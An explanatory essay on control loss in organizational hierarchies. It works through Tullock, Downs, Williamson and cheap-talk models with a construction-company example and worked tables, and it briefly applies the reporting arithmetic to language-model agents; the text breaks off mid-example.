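# Control loss in hierarchies: how information degrades as it passes through many layers

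## Layers, spans and the ways a report can go wrong

Control loss is the gap between what the top of an organization intends and what the bottom does, to the extent that the gap comes from losses in the reports going up and the orders going down. The head of a large company, ministry or army sees almost none of the work directly and relies on intermediaries, each of whom shortens, misreads or slants what they pass on. Since the 1960s, economists and students of bureaucracy have asked whether these losses accumulate as the number of intermediaries rises, and whether they limit how large an organization can grow before its head stops steering most of it.

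Three American writers gave the question its usual form between 1964 and 1967. Tullock compared a chain of officials to a game of whispering down the lane, in which error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. The passage, quoted by Econlib, appears in *Bureaucracy*, which reprints his 1965 book *The Politics of Bureaucracy*. Downs, in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) and the book-length *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), started from officials who pursue their own interests at least part of the time and distort what they relay. Williamson, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), built the accumulating loss into an economic model of how large a firm should become.

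### One finding, four links

In a construction company, a site engineer might report to a site manager, the site manager to a regional manager, the regional manager to a division head, and the division head to the chief executive. Each rank is a layer. A link is one transfer of a report or an order between adjacent layers, so a hierarchy of n layers has m = n − 1 links. This company has five layers and four links.

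The engineer has drilled twelve concrete cores from the east foundation of a new building. Three broke below the design strength of 30 megapascals, the weakest at 22. The crew poured that part of the foundation on a frosty night, and the engineer suspects that the concrete under the north wall, which nobody has sampled, has the same weakness. The engineer wants no columns to go up until new cores pass. The record, meaning the original logs and observations that someone summarizes, consists of the laboratory sheets, the pouring log and the engineer's notes.

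Suppose first that everyone in the chain is honest and careful but has limited space. The site manager, with a dozen other matters to cover that week, writes that three cores out of twelve fell short at the east foundation and that the engineer wants more tests before loading. This report leaves out the frost and the north wall. The regional manager writes that one site is retesting some concrete. The division head writes that quality checks are continuing at several sites, and the chief executive reads that line among forty others. This is omission, the loss of detail that occurs because each layer passes on less than it receives. Every version is true, but nobody could tell from the last one that the columns should wait.

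Even when everyone tries to pass on everything, they make mistakes. The site manager types 28 instead of 22, and the regional manager, who is handling several sites, mistakenly attaches the finding to the west foundation. Mistakes like these, which differ from reporter to reporter, are random error. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) divides each retelling into four steps, in which the sender formulates and transmits the message and the recipient receives and remembers it. Information can be lost, added or changed at any step without anyone intending it, and a chain of four links has sixteen steps. A public-choice scholar writing on Econlib once described a Massachusetts blizzard to students in Louisiana as a hurricane with snow. The phrase conveyed how serious the storm was, but a listener who took it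 literally would have passed on something false.

Random errors partly cancel when someone combines many reports. If ten sites each have three weak cores, and some site managers report one too many and others one too few, the total still comes out near thirty. But an error in the report on the east foundation does not cancel, because there is only one report on it.

Finally, a report can go wrong even when everyone copies correctly and leaves nothing out, if everyone gains from good news. Officials in Downs's bureaus depend on their superiors for promotion, and a site manager in the same position will find reasons to think that one of three weak cores was badly drilled, and so report two. The regional manager calls the two results borderline, and the division head calls them within the normal range. Errors that run in the same direction across reporters are shared bias, and they do not cancel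 out. Ten sites that each hide one weak core report twenty instead of thirty, and a hundred such sites report two hundred instead of three hundred. More reports only make the chief executive more confident in the wrong figure. Shared bias also has causes other than ambition. Ten laboratories that calibrate their presses against the same faulty standard will all get readings that are too high, even if their staff are honest.

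In a real chain the three faults occur together, and the person at the top sees only the final message. A busy, careless or frightened summarizer may have written "Checks continuing." The remedy depends on which. A longer report would restore what a busy summarizer left out, and a second reporter might catch a careless one's mistakes, but a second reporter with the same boss and the same hopes as a frightened one would add nothing.

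### How many links a workforce needs

The number of links depends on how many people do the work and on how many subordinates report to each superior. That second number is the span of control, s. A chief executive with span s has s people one link below, each of whom has s people below them, which makes s² at two links and s^m at m links. To reach N workers the company therefore needs s^m = N, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

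m = log N / log s,

rounded up to a whole number. With 10,000 workers and a span of 10, that is 4 / 1, or four links, as in the construction company. With a span of 100 it is 4 / 2, or two. The wider span also does away with most of the managers: the four-link company has 1,111 of them, counting the chief executive, and the two-link company has 101.

| Workers | Links at span 5 | Links at span 10 | Links at span 100 |
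|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The formula describes an idealized company in which every manager has the same span, everyone answers to one superior and only the bottom layer does the productive work. It still shows how slowly depth grows with size. At a span of 10, a company has to become ten times larger before it needs one more link. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) reported that no American business at the time of the research had more than a million employees or more than ten hierarchical levels (nine links). The debate over control loss in companies is therefore about chains of at most nine links. If each link lost only one percent, nine links would lose about nine percent, which a chief executive could tolerate. The loss per link would have to be much larger to limit the size of a firm.

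A company could have fewer layers if it widened spans so that each manager supervised more people, but managers' time and understanding are limited. Canbäck, summarizing Williamson, explains that growth adds layers because one manager cannot understand every aspect of a complex organization. A manager who spent a forty-hour week only on subordinates would have four hours for each of ten, or twenty-four minutes for each of a hundred. A manager with a hundred reports to read will leave out more of each. Narrow spans allow closer attention, but information must be retold more times. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn conclude that the net effect can go either way, depending on whether overstretched managers or extra links cause the larger loss.

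This arithmetic does not depend on who fills the layers. A language-model agent is an AI system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that takes actions and writes reports to people or to other agents. When one agent reads the reports of a hundred others and writes a page for a human manager, the reports cross one link and the page crosses another. An agent does not have a forty-hour week, so the limit on its span will differ from a person's. Only experiments can show how much it leaves out, garbles or slants at each link. Its record, in the sense defined above, is the log of the commands it ran and the results that came back.

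### Reports up, orders down

Suppose the engineer's finding happens to arrive intact, and the chief executive orders that no columns go up on any foundation poured in frost until new cores pass. The division head tells the regions to take particular care with winter foundations. The regional manager asks for retesting where the schedule allows. The site manager orders the tests and lets the crew carry on with the columns in the meantime. Downs describes how officials, as they work out what orders mean for their subordinates, interpret them to benefit themselves, their section or a favorite policy. Unlike a report, which loses detail on the way up, an order has to gain detail on the way down, because a crew can't act on "take care" until someone decides what care involves. Each layer that adds detail has some freedom to choose what is convenient for it.

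The Econlib writer uses "authority leakage" (Downs's term) for orders and "information leakage" for reports. The classic models treat the two together, and Williamson's reasons for doing so, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote at length, are persuasive. Managers ask for data, decide, and send instructions back through the same intermediaries, so an added layer lengthens both paths. In the four-link company, an answer from the bottom and the order that follows it cross eight links in total. As a company grows, a chief executive who was already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by learning less about the old ones, and has less time to spell out instructions to any of them.

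Williamson uses "control loss" to mean the combined deterioration of the data that reach the top and the instructions that reach the bottom. He holds that it would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, and would be worse if they did not. He measures it at each link by the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. This fraction, the per-link fidelity a, lies between 0 and 1. Cumulative control is the fraction of what the top intends that the bottom carries out.

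One number is convenient, but it covers two quantities that can vary separately. One is how accurate the top's picture is, and the other is how far the bottom does what the top wants. The chief executive whose order was softened had a perfect picture but little control. When the report is softened, the chief executive wrongly believes that the foundation is sound and orders the columns up on schedule, and the crew obeys exactly. Whether that counts as control loss depends on whether one compares the crew's work with the order or with its aim, a building that stands. Williamson's definition refers to the top executive's objectives, so by that definition it does. In a third case, which is probably common, the site manager quietly has the foundation repaired and reports nothing. The chief executive's picture is then wrong, but the company does what the chief executive would have wanted.

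Downs states the two failures as separate hypotheses. Distorted reports may give the top a picture that is too optimistic and reflects its own preconceptions, while distorted orders may leave the behavior of low-level officials largely unrelated to the top's goals. He claims only that distortions tend to accumulate "under many frequently-encountered conditions", which is more cautious than the telephone-game comparison suggests. Williamson relied on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments in serial reproduction, in which people pass a message along a chain and each sees only the previous person's version. These experiments measure how well a message survives, so using them to judge how well employees follow orders requires a further assumption. The site manager with the quiet repair is a reason to be wary of that assumption.

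### Where the question came from

Economists came to the subject from a puzzle about firms. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when prices can coordinate production without anyone giving orders. He answered that using markets has costs, because a buyer has to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to obey an employer within certain limits. But if organizing work inside a firm saves these costs, why does one big firm not carry out all production?

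Coase offered three explanations for why firms stop growing. The cost of organizing one more transaction may rise as the firm grows, until it equals the cost of leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. The person in charge may begin to make worse use of labor and materials. And the firm may have to pay more for some of what it needs, because small firms have other attractions, such as the chance to run one's own business instead of a department in a large one. The first two explanations probably amount to what economists called diminishing returns to management. Coase expected both organizing costs and losses from poor use of resources to grow as a firm's transactions spread over more places, became less alike, and faced more frequent price changes. He did not list layers of managers among these factors. Inventions that make it cheaper to organize at a distance, such as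 the telephone and the telegraph, would tend to make firms larger, but an invention that cut the cost of using markets even more would make them smaller.

That left open why a manager's returns should diminish. In *The economics of knowledge and the knowledge of economics*, a lecture to the American Economic Association, Boulding (1966) suggested that the trouble lay in what the manager was told. He said that almost all organizational structures tend to produce false images in the decision-maker's mind, and that the larger and more authoritarian the organization, the more likely its heads are to operate in "purely imaginary worlds". He thought this perhaps the most fundamental reason to expect diminishing returns to scale. In Coase's account, an overloaded manager misplaces resources for lack of time or skill, but Boulding's manager could have plenty of both and still decide badly. Only size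 enters the arithmetic of links. Authoritarian rule would work mainly through shared bias, since it gives every subordinate the same reason to soften bad news. Williamson used Boulding's remark to introduce his article of the following year, in which he looked for the diminishing returns in the losses between one layer and the next.

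## Tullock: error multiplies with the length of the chain

Two years before Williamson's article, Tullock published a book about government offices that centered on the losses between layers. *The Politics of Bureaucracy* began as a manuscript he wrote in the 1950s, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, and drew on his nine years in the American foreign service. Its main character is an official Tullock calls the "reference politician". As Coyne explains in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*, people in a market deal with each other as equals who can make a contract or walk away, but an office consists of superiors and subordinates. The reference politician is both. He writes reports for people who control his career and reads reports by people whose careers he controls.

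Tullock develops his argument about information in the chapters "Whispering Down the Lane", "A Mental Experiment", "The Experiment Continued" and "Limitations on Organizational Tasks". He bases it on claims about how people copy messages, how much a superior can take in, and how subordinates win promotion.

### Copying, attention and promotion

In Tullock's whispering game, error grows exponentially with both the number of people and the complexity of the message. He calls this error "noise," a term from communications theory, and it arises even when nobody has a motive to distort the message.

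A superior can also read and check only so much. Coyne explains that superiors must combine what their subordinates tell them and make sure those subordinates comply, and that both jobs grow with the number of subordinates. Tullock concludes that to handle all the relevant information, a large organization would need "a level of talent for the higher officials hundreds of times as great" as that of the lowest ranks. Nobody has that much talent, so senior officials often show in public "the most egregious ignorance concerning the area that they allegedly supervise". Tullock assumes that senior officials need to know most of what the lowest ranks know. A chief executive who hears only about the one foundation that might fail doesn't need superhuman talent, provided that the people below pick out the right foundation.

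Tullock doubted that they would. In his Mises Wire essay *Why the Bureaucracy Keeps Getting Bigger*, the economist Murray Rothbard describes the official theory that Tullock was attacking. In that theory, each rank passes up only the important information, until the president receives a two-page memo that distills the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence agents. The theory assumes that each official wants to pass on the truth. But promotion depends on pleasing superiors, and in Rothbard's example an envoy who reports that a policy is failing in Croatia gets a reputation as a troublemaker, which the ruler remembers even if events later prove the envoy right.

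Promotion also changes who fills the upper ranks. *Three Views of Bureaucracy (Part 2)* (2011), a post on the blog A Curious Miscellany of Items Philosophical, Historical, and Literary, retells Tullock's comparison of promotion with uranium enrichment, in which a gas passes through a series of filters and each one slightly raises the share of the lighter isotope. Schemers behave honestly most of the time, because honesty usually serves a career well. When a dishonest act would help them advance, scrupulous people refuse and schemers do not, so the schemers move up even though bosses do not set out to promote them. Each round of promotion therefore leaves a larger share of people who would soften a report if it helped them. Tullock thinks promotion also selects for intelligence, mostly the kind used to work out what a superior wants to hear.

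The blogger, who once worked for a teachers' union, objects that many employees make sacrifices for their organization's goals. Haeffele and Hobson, who teach Tullock's book to graduate students and wrote about it on Econlib, treat Tullock's official as representative and don't expect every official to behave like him. The objection weakens the claims about promotion but not the claim about copying, because devoted employees also mishear and abbreviate messages.

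### How fast the error grows

Suppose each link preserves a fixed fraction a of the accurate content that reaches it. After m links, the accurate share is a^m, which decays exponentially, and the error share is 1 − a^m. Each link adds less error than the one before, because it can only distort content that earlier links left intact, and the error share approaches 100 percent without reaching it. The table uses a = 0.9.

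| Links | Accurate share | Error share | Error per unit of accurate content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 66% | 34% | 0.52 |
| 9 | 39% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 7.2 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 67 |

The first link adds ten percentage points of error and the ninth adds about four. On this reading, Tullock's "exponentially" fits the decline in accuracy but not the growth in the share of error. For some messages, the error share stops rising much sooner. If a report is a yes or no, and each person has a one-in-ten chance of reversing it, the answer is wrong 30 percent of the time after four links. After many links it is wrong about half the time, because a second reversal restores the original answer.

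Tullock's word does fit some other quantities. The last column of the table measures error against the accurate content that remains, which is a natural way to think about noise. It equals 1/a^m − 1 and grows faster with each link. A cost estimate that every official raises by 10 percent also compounds, and is 46 percent too high after four links and 136 percent too high after nine.

Complexity matters most when the reader needs the whole message. Suppose the chief executive of the construction company has to know where the weak concrete is, how weak it is, what caused it and what the engineer wants done. If each detail has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of the four links, it has a 66 percent chance of reaching the top. If the details survive independently, all four arrive only 19 percent of the time, because the exponent is the number of details multiplied by the number of links.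 The true chance is probably higher, because a manager who leaves out the frost is likely to leave out the north wall too.

Tullock's account of promotion suggests that links may not all lose the same fraction. If the upper ranks hold more people skilled at pleasing their superiors, fidelity should fall toward the top. With fidelities of 95, 90, 85 and 80 percent on the way up, the four links add 5, 9.5, 12.8 and 14.5 percentage points of error. The error share then accelerates, at least over a short chain, although it cannot pass 100 percent. Tullock offers no measurements to show whether fidelity in real offices falls toward the top or stays constant.

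### Tasks that no hierarchy can do

Tullock's conclusions about organizations need only the weaker claim that accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. He concludes that the larger a bureau is, the less its head can know about it, and the more time subordinates spend on things the head opposes or doesn't care about. He adds that some tasks may need more internal coordination than any hierarchy large enough to perform them can achieve.

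Suppose a job takes 10,000 workers and fails unless at least 80 percent of their work follows the plan. With a span of 10 people per manager, there are four links between the top and the workers, and at a loss of 10 percent per link only 66 percent of the work follows the plan. An organization of 100 workers, with two links, would reach 81 percent but is a hundred times too small for the job. Better managers or wider spans might solve the problem, but adding staff would make it worse.

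Tullock therefore advises an organization to keep to work that is easy to supervise, give its lower ranks routine tasks, inspect their work at random, or accept that they will do some things their own way. It can also move decisions down the hierarchy, which shortens the chain and simplifies the messages. But as Coyne points out, the people who now make the decisions may pursue goals of their own, so they need supervision too.

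Tullock compares the United States Army with ordinary drivers. The army has long struggled to supply spare parts for its largely standardized vehicles, while private owners of many different makes get parts without much trouble. He credits the market, which coordinates suppliers without sending orders through ranks. The example is evidence that hierarchies coordinate some things badly, but it doesn't show that the number of ranks is responsible, since markets differ from armies in many other ways.

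Coyne applies the argument to the occupation of Iraq. L. Paul Bremer, who ran the civil administration from May 2003 to June 2004, dismissed and banned thousands of members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from government and military posts. Coyne attributes Bremer's actions in part to the poor information that reaches the head of such a large organization. But he also writes that Bremer and officials in Washington did not consult people on the ground. That failure would leave leaders uninformed even in a short chain. Some commanders, including Major General David Petraeus, defied the order and created employment programs for the dismissed Baathists. By Tullock's measure this was low-level activity that the top opposed, but if Coyne is right about the policy, it was better than what the top had ordered.

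### A loss of 25 percent at every stage

In *Economic Hierarchies, Organization and the Structure of Production* (1992), Tullock started from Coase's question about firms and quantified the loss of control. *Long Review*, which quotes the book at length, reproduces his thought experiment. Forty people each perform ten acts a day that affect the outside world. One of them wants to control the rest, but at first he controls only his own ten of the 400 daily acts. He then becomes dictator, with three subordinates who each supervise three people, who each supervise three more. The 27 people at the bottom, three links below him, do the work, and the other 13, including the dictator, only supervise.

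The workers perform 270 acts. Tullock assumes that the dictator loses a quarter of his control at each stage, so 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent, of those acts follow his wishes (Tullock's own figure is 43). About 114 acts do what he wants, and the other 156 bear no relation to it. Even in a state of forty people, more than half of the work at the bottom is uncoordinated. The dictator still gets eleven times as many of the acts he wants as before.

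Tullock then removes the bottom rank from the hierarchy. The dictator now controls nine workers two links below him, and 56 percent of their 90 acts, or about 50, follow his wishes. The other 27 people do as they please. The dictator might still prefer this arrangement if those 50 acts matter most to him. In another version, the dictator spends a third of his time acting for himself, a third running a small hierarchy and a third running a large one over everyone else. He then gets only 43 acts that he wants, but the three he performs himself are exactly right. The 1965 book warned against giving hierarchies tasks that need too much coordination, and here the dictator decides which tasks deserve the little coordination available.

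In the larger hierarchy, a smaller share of the workers' acts follow the dictator's wishes, but more acts do in total. Each added layer triples the number of workers and keeps three quarters of the control, so the number of acts that follow his wishes grows by a factor of 2.25. Adding a layer increases that number whenever the span multiplied by the per-link fidelity is more than one. Control loss can therefore stop growth only in combination with something else, such as the wages paid for work that doesn't serve the dictator.

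The reviewer asks how many of the original 390 acts the dictator would have liked anyway, which Tullock leaves open. If a fraction r of uncoordinated acts suit the dictator, he starts with 10 + 390r welcome acts and ends with 114 + 156r. Taking power therefore makes him worse off once r exceeds about 44 percent, because a dozen people who used to do useful work now supervise. The reviewer also objects that Tullock treats every stray act as irrelevant, when some would be quiet sabotage and others attempts to help that miss the point.

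The later book treats companies as hierarchies with the same internal faults. Tullock describes an embassy official who might run "an apparatus of propaganda" to feed his superior good news, and he expects similar maneuvering in corporations. But a company's head office can also look at each division's profit, which doesn't depend on how tactfully a manager phrases a report, although it doesn't show how much of the result came from luck or weak competitors. A legal department's costs are easy to count but its benefits are not, so the head office has to depend on what people tell it. Unlike a government bureau, a bloated company also risks a takeover, after which the new owners tend to cut staff.

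Tullock could not derive the best structure from this. Some retailers buy through wholesalers, while others in the same business belong to centralized chains such as Safeway or operate as franchises, and he admitted that he could not find out why. If losses between layers decided which companies survive, competition should have pushed similar businesses toward a similar number of layers. The variety suggests that other considerations often outweigh these losses.

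### Gathering more and transmitting less

Public choice is the branch of economics that studies politics and other decisions made outside markets. Its theorists have used Tullock's account of bureaucracy less than other accounts, according to *Bureaucracy and the economic organization of political enterprise* (2022), but Jon Murphy takes it up in a working paper called "Experts Whispering Down the Lane". In his summary of the paper on Econlib, a vice president of marketing asks a manager how to sell a new product, the manager asks a team, and the team's opinion is summarized twice on its way back. Murphy's "information leakage" occurs in those summaries. Experts, by which he means people paid for their opinions, have to choose between jargon that outsiders misread and plain words that lose precision. A puzzled vice president cannot easily ask the team what it meant, because the question and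 the answer also have to pass through the manager.

Haeffele and Hobson describe Tullock's chain as losing information in both directions. Murphy adds a reason to tolerate the losses, which is that a larger bureaucracy gathers more information than a small one, even though it transmits that information less reliably. From these opposing effects he infers that an optimal size exists in theory, but he does not say what it is.

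The inference also requires that new experts increasingly repeat what others have already found, because otherwise no optimal size exists. Suppose each supervisor has 10 subordinates and each link loses 10 percent of the information. Another layer means ten times as many experts. If they gathered ten times as much information, nine times as much would reach the top, so growth would always increase what the top receives. With these numbers, the extra layer does harm once ten times the staff gathers less than 11 percent more. The construction company would reach that point quickly if it paid ten laboratories to test the same twelve cores, and much later if it sent them to ten different sites.

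## Downs: officials filter what they send upward

Tullock's dictator loses a quarter of his control at each stage, but Tullock does not say which officials cause the loss or what they gain from it. Downs started with the officials. He assumed that they pursue their interests rationally, meaning that they attempt less of anything that comes to require more time, effort or money. If a superior who decides on promotions dislikes bad news, honesty makes promotion harder to get, and officials will be less honest.

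### Five kinds of official

Downs calls an organization a bureau if it has four features. It is so large that its highest-ranking members know less than half of the others personally. Most members work there full time and live mainly on their pay. It hires and promotes people, at least in theory, for how well they do their jobs, not for their birth or because outsiders elected them. It does not sell most of its output on a market. By this test, the University of California and the Chinese Communist army were bureaus and General Motors was not, although a department inside a carmaker could be one. The features that matter most for reporting are promotion by superiors, which gives officials a reason to care what their superiors think, and the lack of sales, which leaves superiors with no outside figure to check officials' reports against.

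These officials want power, income, prestige, security and convenience, but they also take pride in good work, feel loyalty and wish to serve the public. Downs sorts them into five types by which goals dominate. Climbers and conservers are purely self-interested, while zealots, advocates and statesmen mix self-interest with loyalty to something larger. The last column of the table applies his definitions to the report on the weak foundation.

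| Official | Main goals | Likely slant in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Climber | Power, income and prestige | Plays down weak concrete on their own site and plays it up on a rival's |
| Conserver | Security and convenience | Leaves out whatever might bring an inquiry or a new procedure |
| Zealot | Power, and one narrow policy | Dwells on the frost if campaigning against winter building, and otherwise ignores it |
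| Advocate | Power, and the good of a section or organization | Tells colleagues everything and gives outsiders a softer version |
| Statesman | Power, and the good of society | Reports the danger in full, whoever looks bad |

Wikisum's *Downs*, a set of unsigned student notes on the 1967 book, adds that an official's type depends on temperament, the pressures of the post, and the chance of getting what that type wants. Zealots antagonize their colleagues by refusing to be impartial, and organizations almost never give them top posts. Natural statesmen are misfits, and the demands of office push most of them to act like advocates. If this is right, the upper levels of a hierarchy consist mostly of climbers, conservers and advocates.

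Advocates are impartial within their own territory but favor it when dealing with the rest of the organization, so the damage they do depends on where its boundary lies. A regional manager of this type would judge fairly between two sites that both want money for repairs, and would seem honest to the site managers, but would then tell the division head that the region has no serious problems.

### Half at every link

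All of these officials, including the statesmen, have limited time, and Downs assumes that they can consider only so many issues at once and absorb only so much data about each. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) credits him with the conclusion that an official can effectively hear from fewer people in a given period as their messages get longer. A manager who can read fifty pages a day can take in ten five-page reports or fifty one-page reports.

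If a hierarchy has seven layers and each official passes on half of what arrives, six halvings leave 1/64, or about 1.6 percent, so 10,000 pages of records at the bottom become 156 at the top. Downs's own paper shows how severe a single condensation can be. The American Economic Association gave him 3,300 words for a theory that filled a book of about 180,000. Explaining the model left him 1,500 words for its implications, less than 1 percent of the book's length, and he cut all the explanatory material. Readers of the paper therefore learn that distortion accumulates under many common conditions, but not what those conditions are.

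However officials choose what to pass on, 1/64 of the information reaches the chief executive, whose safety depends on which 1/64 it is. If officials choose at random, the engineer's finding has one chance in 64 of reaching the top. If each official recognizes that the foundation is dangerous and has a 95 percent chance of passing the finding on, it reaches the top 74 percent of the time. If each finds it embarrassing and passes it on only 30 percent of the time, it reaches the top less than once in a thousand times.

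More layers need not mean more omission. According to Brookings' *Thickening Government*, John F. Kennedy's senior appointees in 1960 came in four layers, from secretary down to deputy assistant secretary, and the number of layers had tripled by 1992. If every link between layers halved the information, the three links in four layers would leave one-eighth of it, and the eleven links in twelve layers would leave 1/2,048, which no secretary would accept. But if the secretary reads as much as before and the lowest layer writes as much as before, one-eighth still gets through, and each of the eleven links needs to drop only 17 percent. Overall omission then depends on how much the bottom writes and how much the top can read. The added links still do harm, because each gives one more person a chance to misunderstand or slant the message. Brookings reports that information is distorted on the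 way up and guidance is lost on the way down.

### How a small slant accumulates

Suppose that half the items at the bottom are good news and half are bad, that everyone still cuts half of what they receive, and that a good item is one and a half times as likely as a bad one to survive each cut. After one link, 60 percent of the items are good news. The odds in favor of good news grow by a factor of 1.5 per link, so the share is 84 percent after four links and 92 percent after six. Almost everything seems to the chief executive to be going well, although nobody has written anything false.

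This calculation assumes that all six officials slant their reports the same way. If one of them is campaigning for a larger safety budget and favors bad news just as strongly, that official's slant cancels out one of the others, and the share at the top falls back to 84 percent. The calculation also assumes that the reader has no information beyond the report. Both conditions are common in a bureau, where each official's promotion depends on the person above and there are no sales figures to check the reports against. A slant toward good news from below is therefore more likely to grow than to correct itself.

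Downs expects the information that reaches top officials to be optimistic and to confirm what they already believe. These two biases usually have the same effect, because most leaders believe that their policies work. They conflict when a new director arrives convinced that a program is failing, since subordinates who want to please the director will then collect evidence of its failures.

China's grain reports of 1958 and 1959 were optimistic and also matched what Mao Zedong already believed. According to *What the boss wants to hear …* (2018), Mao was certain that collective farms would produce far more than private ones, and party officials in many provinces reported inflated harvests. The central state shifted resources away from agriculture, and at least twenty million people died in the famine. The case shows that confirming a leader's assumption can be deadly, but it is weak evidence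 that the number of layers matters, because many provinces erred in the same direction and a single link between them and Beijing would have been enough to mislead the center.

### Authority leakage and the Law of Diminishing Control

Authority leakage, Downs's term for the loss in orders, can occur without disobedience when officials settle the unclear parts of an order to suit themselves. Information lost from reports can hide this leakage from the top. Suppose that subordinates carry out 90 percent of an order's intent at each link, and that each report on the results leaves out a quarter of the shortfall it should contain. The table compares the actual results with those reported to the top.

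| Links | Share of the order carried out | Share the top believes has been carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% |
| 2 | 81% | 89% |
| 4 | 66% | 89% |
| 6 | 53% | 92% |
| 9 | 39% | 95% |

Beyond three links, each added link makes performance worse but the reports more favorable. A chief executive who compared two divisions by their own reports would prefer the one with more layers. The exact numbers depend on the assumed rates, but reports eventually become more favorable with depth whenever each link hides a constant fraction of the shortfall.

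Downs thinks leaders are only partly deceived. He writes that every top official realizes that much of what the organization does makes no sense in terms of its formal goals. Top officials therefore fear thorough investigations by outsiders and try not to attract them. This gives them a reason not to examine the reports they receive.

In his 1967 book, Downs stated a Law of Diminishing Control: as an organization grows, those at the top have less control over what it does. The law concerns the organization's size, whereas accumulated loss depends on the number of links in the hierarchy, which grows much more slowly. The law must also refer to the share of activity that the top controls, because Tullock's dictator controlled a shrinking share of a growing number of acts and still got more of what he wanted. Downs made a more modest claim in his 1964 paper, that no one can control even a very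 high percentage of a large organization's official behavior, which could hold even if the organization has stopped growing.

### What does not require self-interest

Much of what Downs claims would hold even if all officials were conscientious, so critics' usual objection to theories like this one, that many officials are conscientious, does not refute it.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
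| No one person knows everything that goes on in a large organization | Limited time |
| The top receives a small fraction of what the bottom knows | Limited time |
| Orders change on the way down | Limited time, because the top cannot spell out every case |
| The top's picture reflects its own preconceptions | Officials who flatter, or busy ones who send only what the superior has asked about |
| The top's picture is too optimistic | A common interest in good news |
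| Orders change to the advantage of those who pass them on | Self-interest or partisan loyalty |

Nautilus Institute cites Downs as saying that significant distortion will occur when many officials each condense a message somewhat before passing it on. This happens whatever their motives. *Information and Communications*, a text on management, distinguishes omitting detail to relieve overload from "selective filtering", which systematically omits certain kinds of information. Technical jargon often loses its meaning on the way up even when everyone copies it faithfully. And when a superior has only two options, such as loading the columns or waiting, staff tend to sort every possible state of the world into two classes, because the decision requires no more than that. If a chief executive later thinks of a third option, nobody will have kept the details it requires.

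One of Downs's hypotheses is that officials' biases produce policies that are simpler, more conservative, narrower and less aware of uncertainty than unbiased officials would choose, especially under time pressure. Some of this could happen without bias, because an honest summarizer in a hurry also cuts the qualifications first. If the reporter is a language-model agent, the claims about condensation apply whenever its reports are limited in length, but the claims about motives apply only if it has something like an interest in what it reports.

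### What a biased reporter can credibly say

*Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* names Downs, Tullock and William Niskanen as pioneers of a field that has since developed sophisticated analytic methods. In Downs's theory, top officials expect distortion and need extra channels to check for it. Economists studying communication asked what a report can still convey when the superior has no such check. The superior interprets the report knowing that the subordinate has an interest, and the subordinate anticipates this.

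The standard model, from Crawford and Sobel (1982), concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify. Suppose that only the engineer knows what repairing the foundation will cost, and that every figure from 0 to 100 thousand dollars is equally likely. The chief executive wants to pay exactly what the repair needs, but the engineer wants 10 thousand more as a margin of safety. If the chief executive believed exact figures, an engineer who needed 40 thousand would ask for 50 thousand. The chief executive would learn to subtract 10 thousand, the engineer would then ask for 60 thousand, and no exact figure would remain credible.

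Vague words can survive. Suppose that the engineer says only "small" or "large", with the dividing line at a cost of x. The chief executive pays the average of the costs that each word covers, which is x/2 for "small" and (x + 100)/2 for "large". The engineer will use the words honestly if, at a cost of exactly x, the two payments are equally attractive. That happens when the sum the engineer wants, x + 10, lies halfway between them:

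x + 10 = x/2 + 25, so x = 30.

The engineer therefore says "small" for repairs up to 30 and receives 15, and says "large" for the rest and receives 65. The chief executive's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 17.6, compared with 29 for paying 50 every time. For an engineer who wants b more than the repair needs, the dividing line is 50 − 2b. It reaches zero at b = 25, and from there on the engineer's reports carry no information. An engineer who wanted only 1 more could credibly distinguish up to seven sizes of repair. The reports lose detail because the two people want different things, even though neither is short of time.

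Now suppose the engineer's message passes through the site manager. On hearing "small", the site manager expects an average cost of 15 and would change the word to "large" only if he wanted more than 40, halfway between the two payments. A site manager who wants up to 25 more or up to 25 less than the repair needs will pass on either word unchanged. Ten such managers in a row would lose no further information, but a single manager outside that range would leave the chief executive with none. If nobody randomizes, adding an intermediary cannot improve communication, because the engineer can foresee which payment each word will finally bring and so faces the same choice as if speaking to the chief executive directly. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada proved the general version in "Hierarchical Cheap Talk", and also that the order of the intermediaries makes no difference when nobody randomizes.

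In Tullock's model every link loses some information, but in the cheap-talk model the most biased person in the chain determines what gets through. Depth matters again if nobody can choose managers for their interests. If one manager in ten is too biased, all three intermediaries in the four-link company will be acceptable 73 percent of the time, and all eight in a nine-link company only 43 percent of the time. The chance that a chain contains no overly biased manager therefore falls exponentially with its length, as information does in Tullock's model.

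### When an intermediary helps

Liang, in *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, credits Ivanov and Ambrus and colleagues with showing that an intermediary can make communication better if his bias runs opposite to the reporter's. The construction company can supply an example. Suppose that the engineer now wants 30 thousand more than the repair needs, which is too much for any direct message to be credible. The site manager, who answers for the budget, wants 15 less than it needs. They can settle into the following pattern:

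- The engineer says "small" if the repair costs less than 10, and otherwise says "large".
- The site manager always passes on "small", and changes "large" to "small" about 7 percent of the time (2 times in 27).
- The chief executive pays 25 on hearing "small" and 55 on hearing "large".

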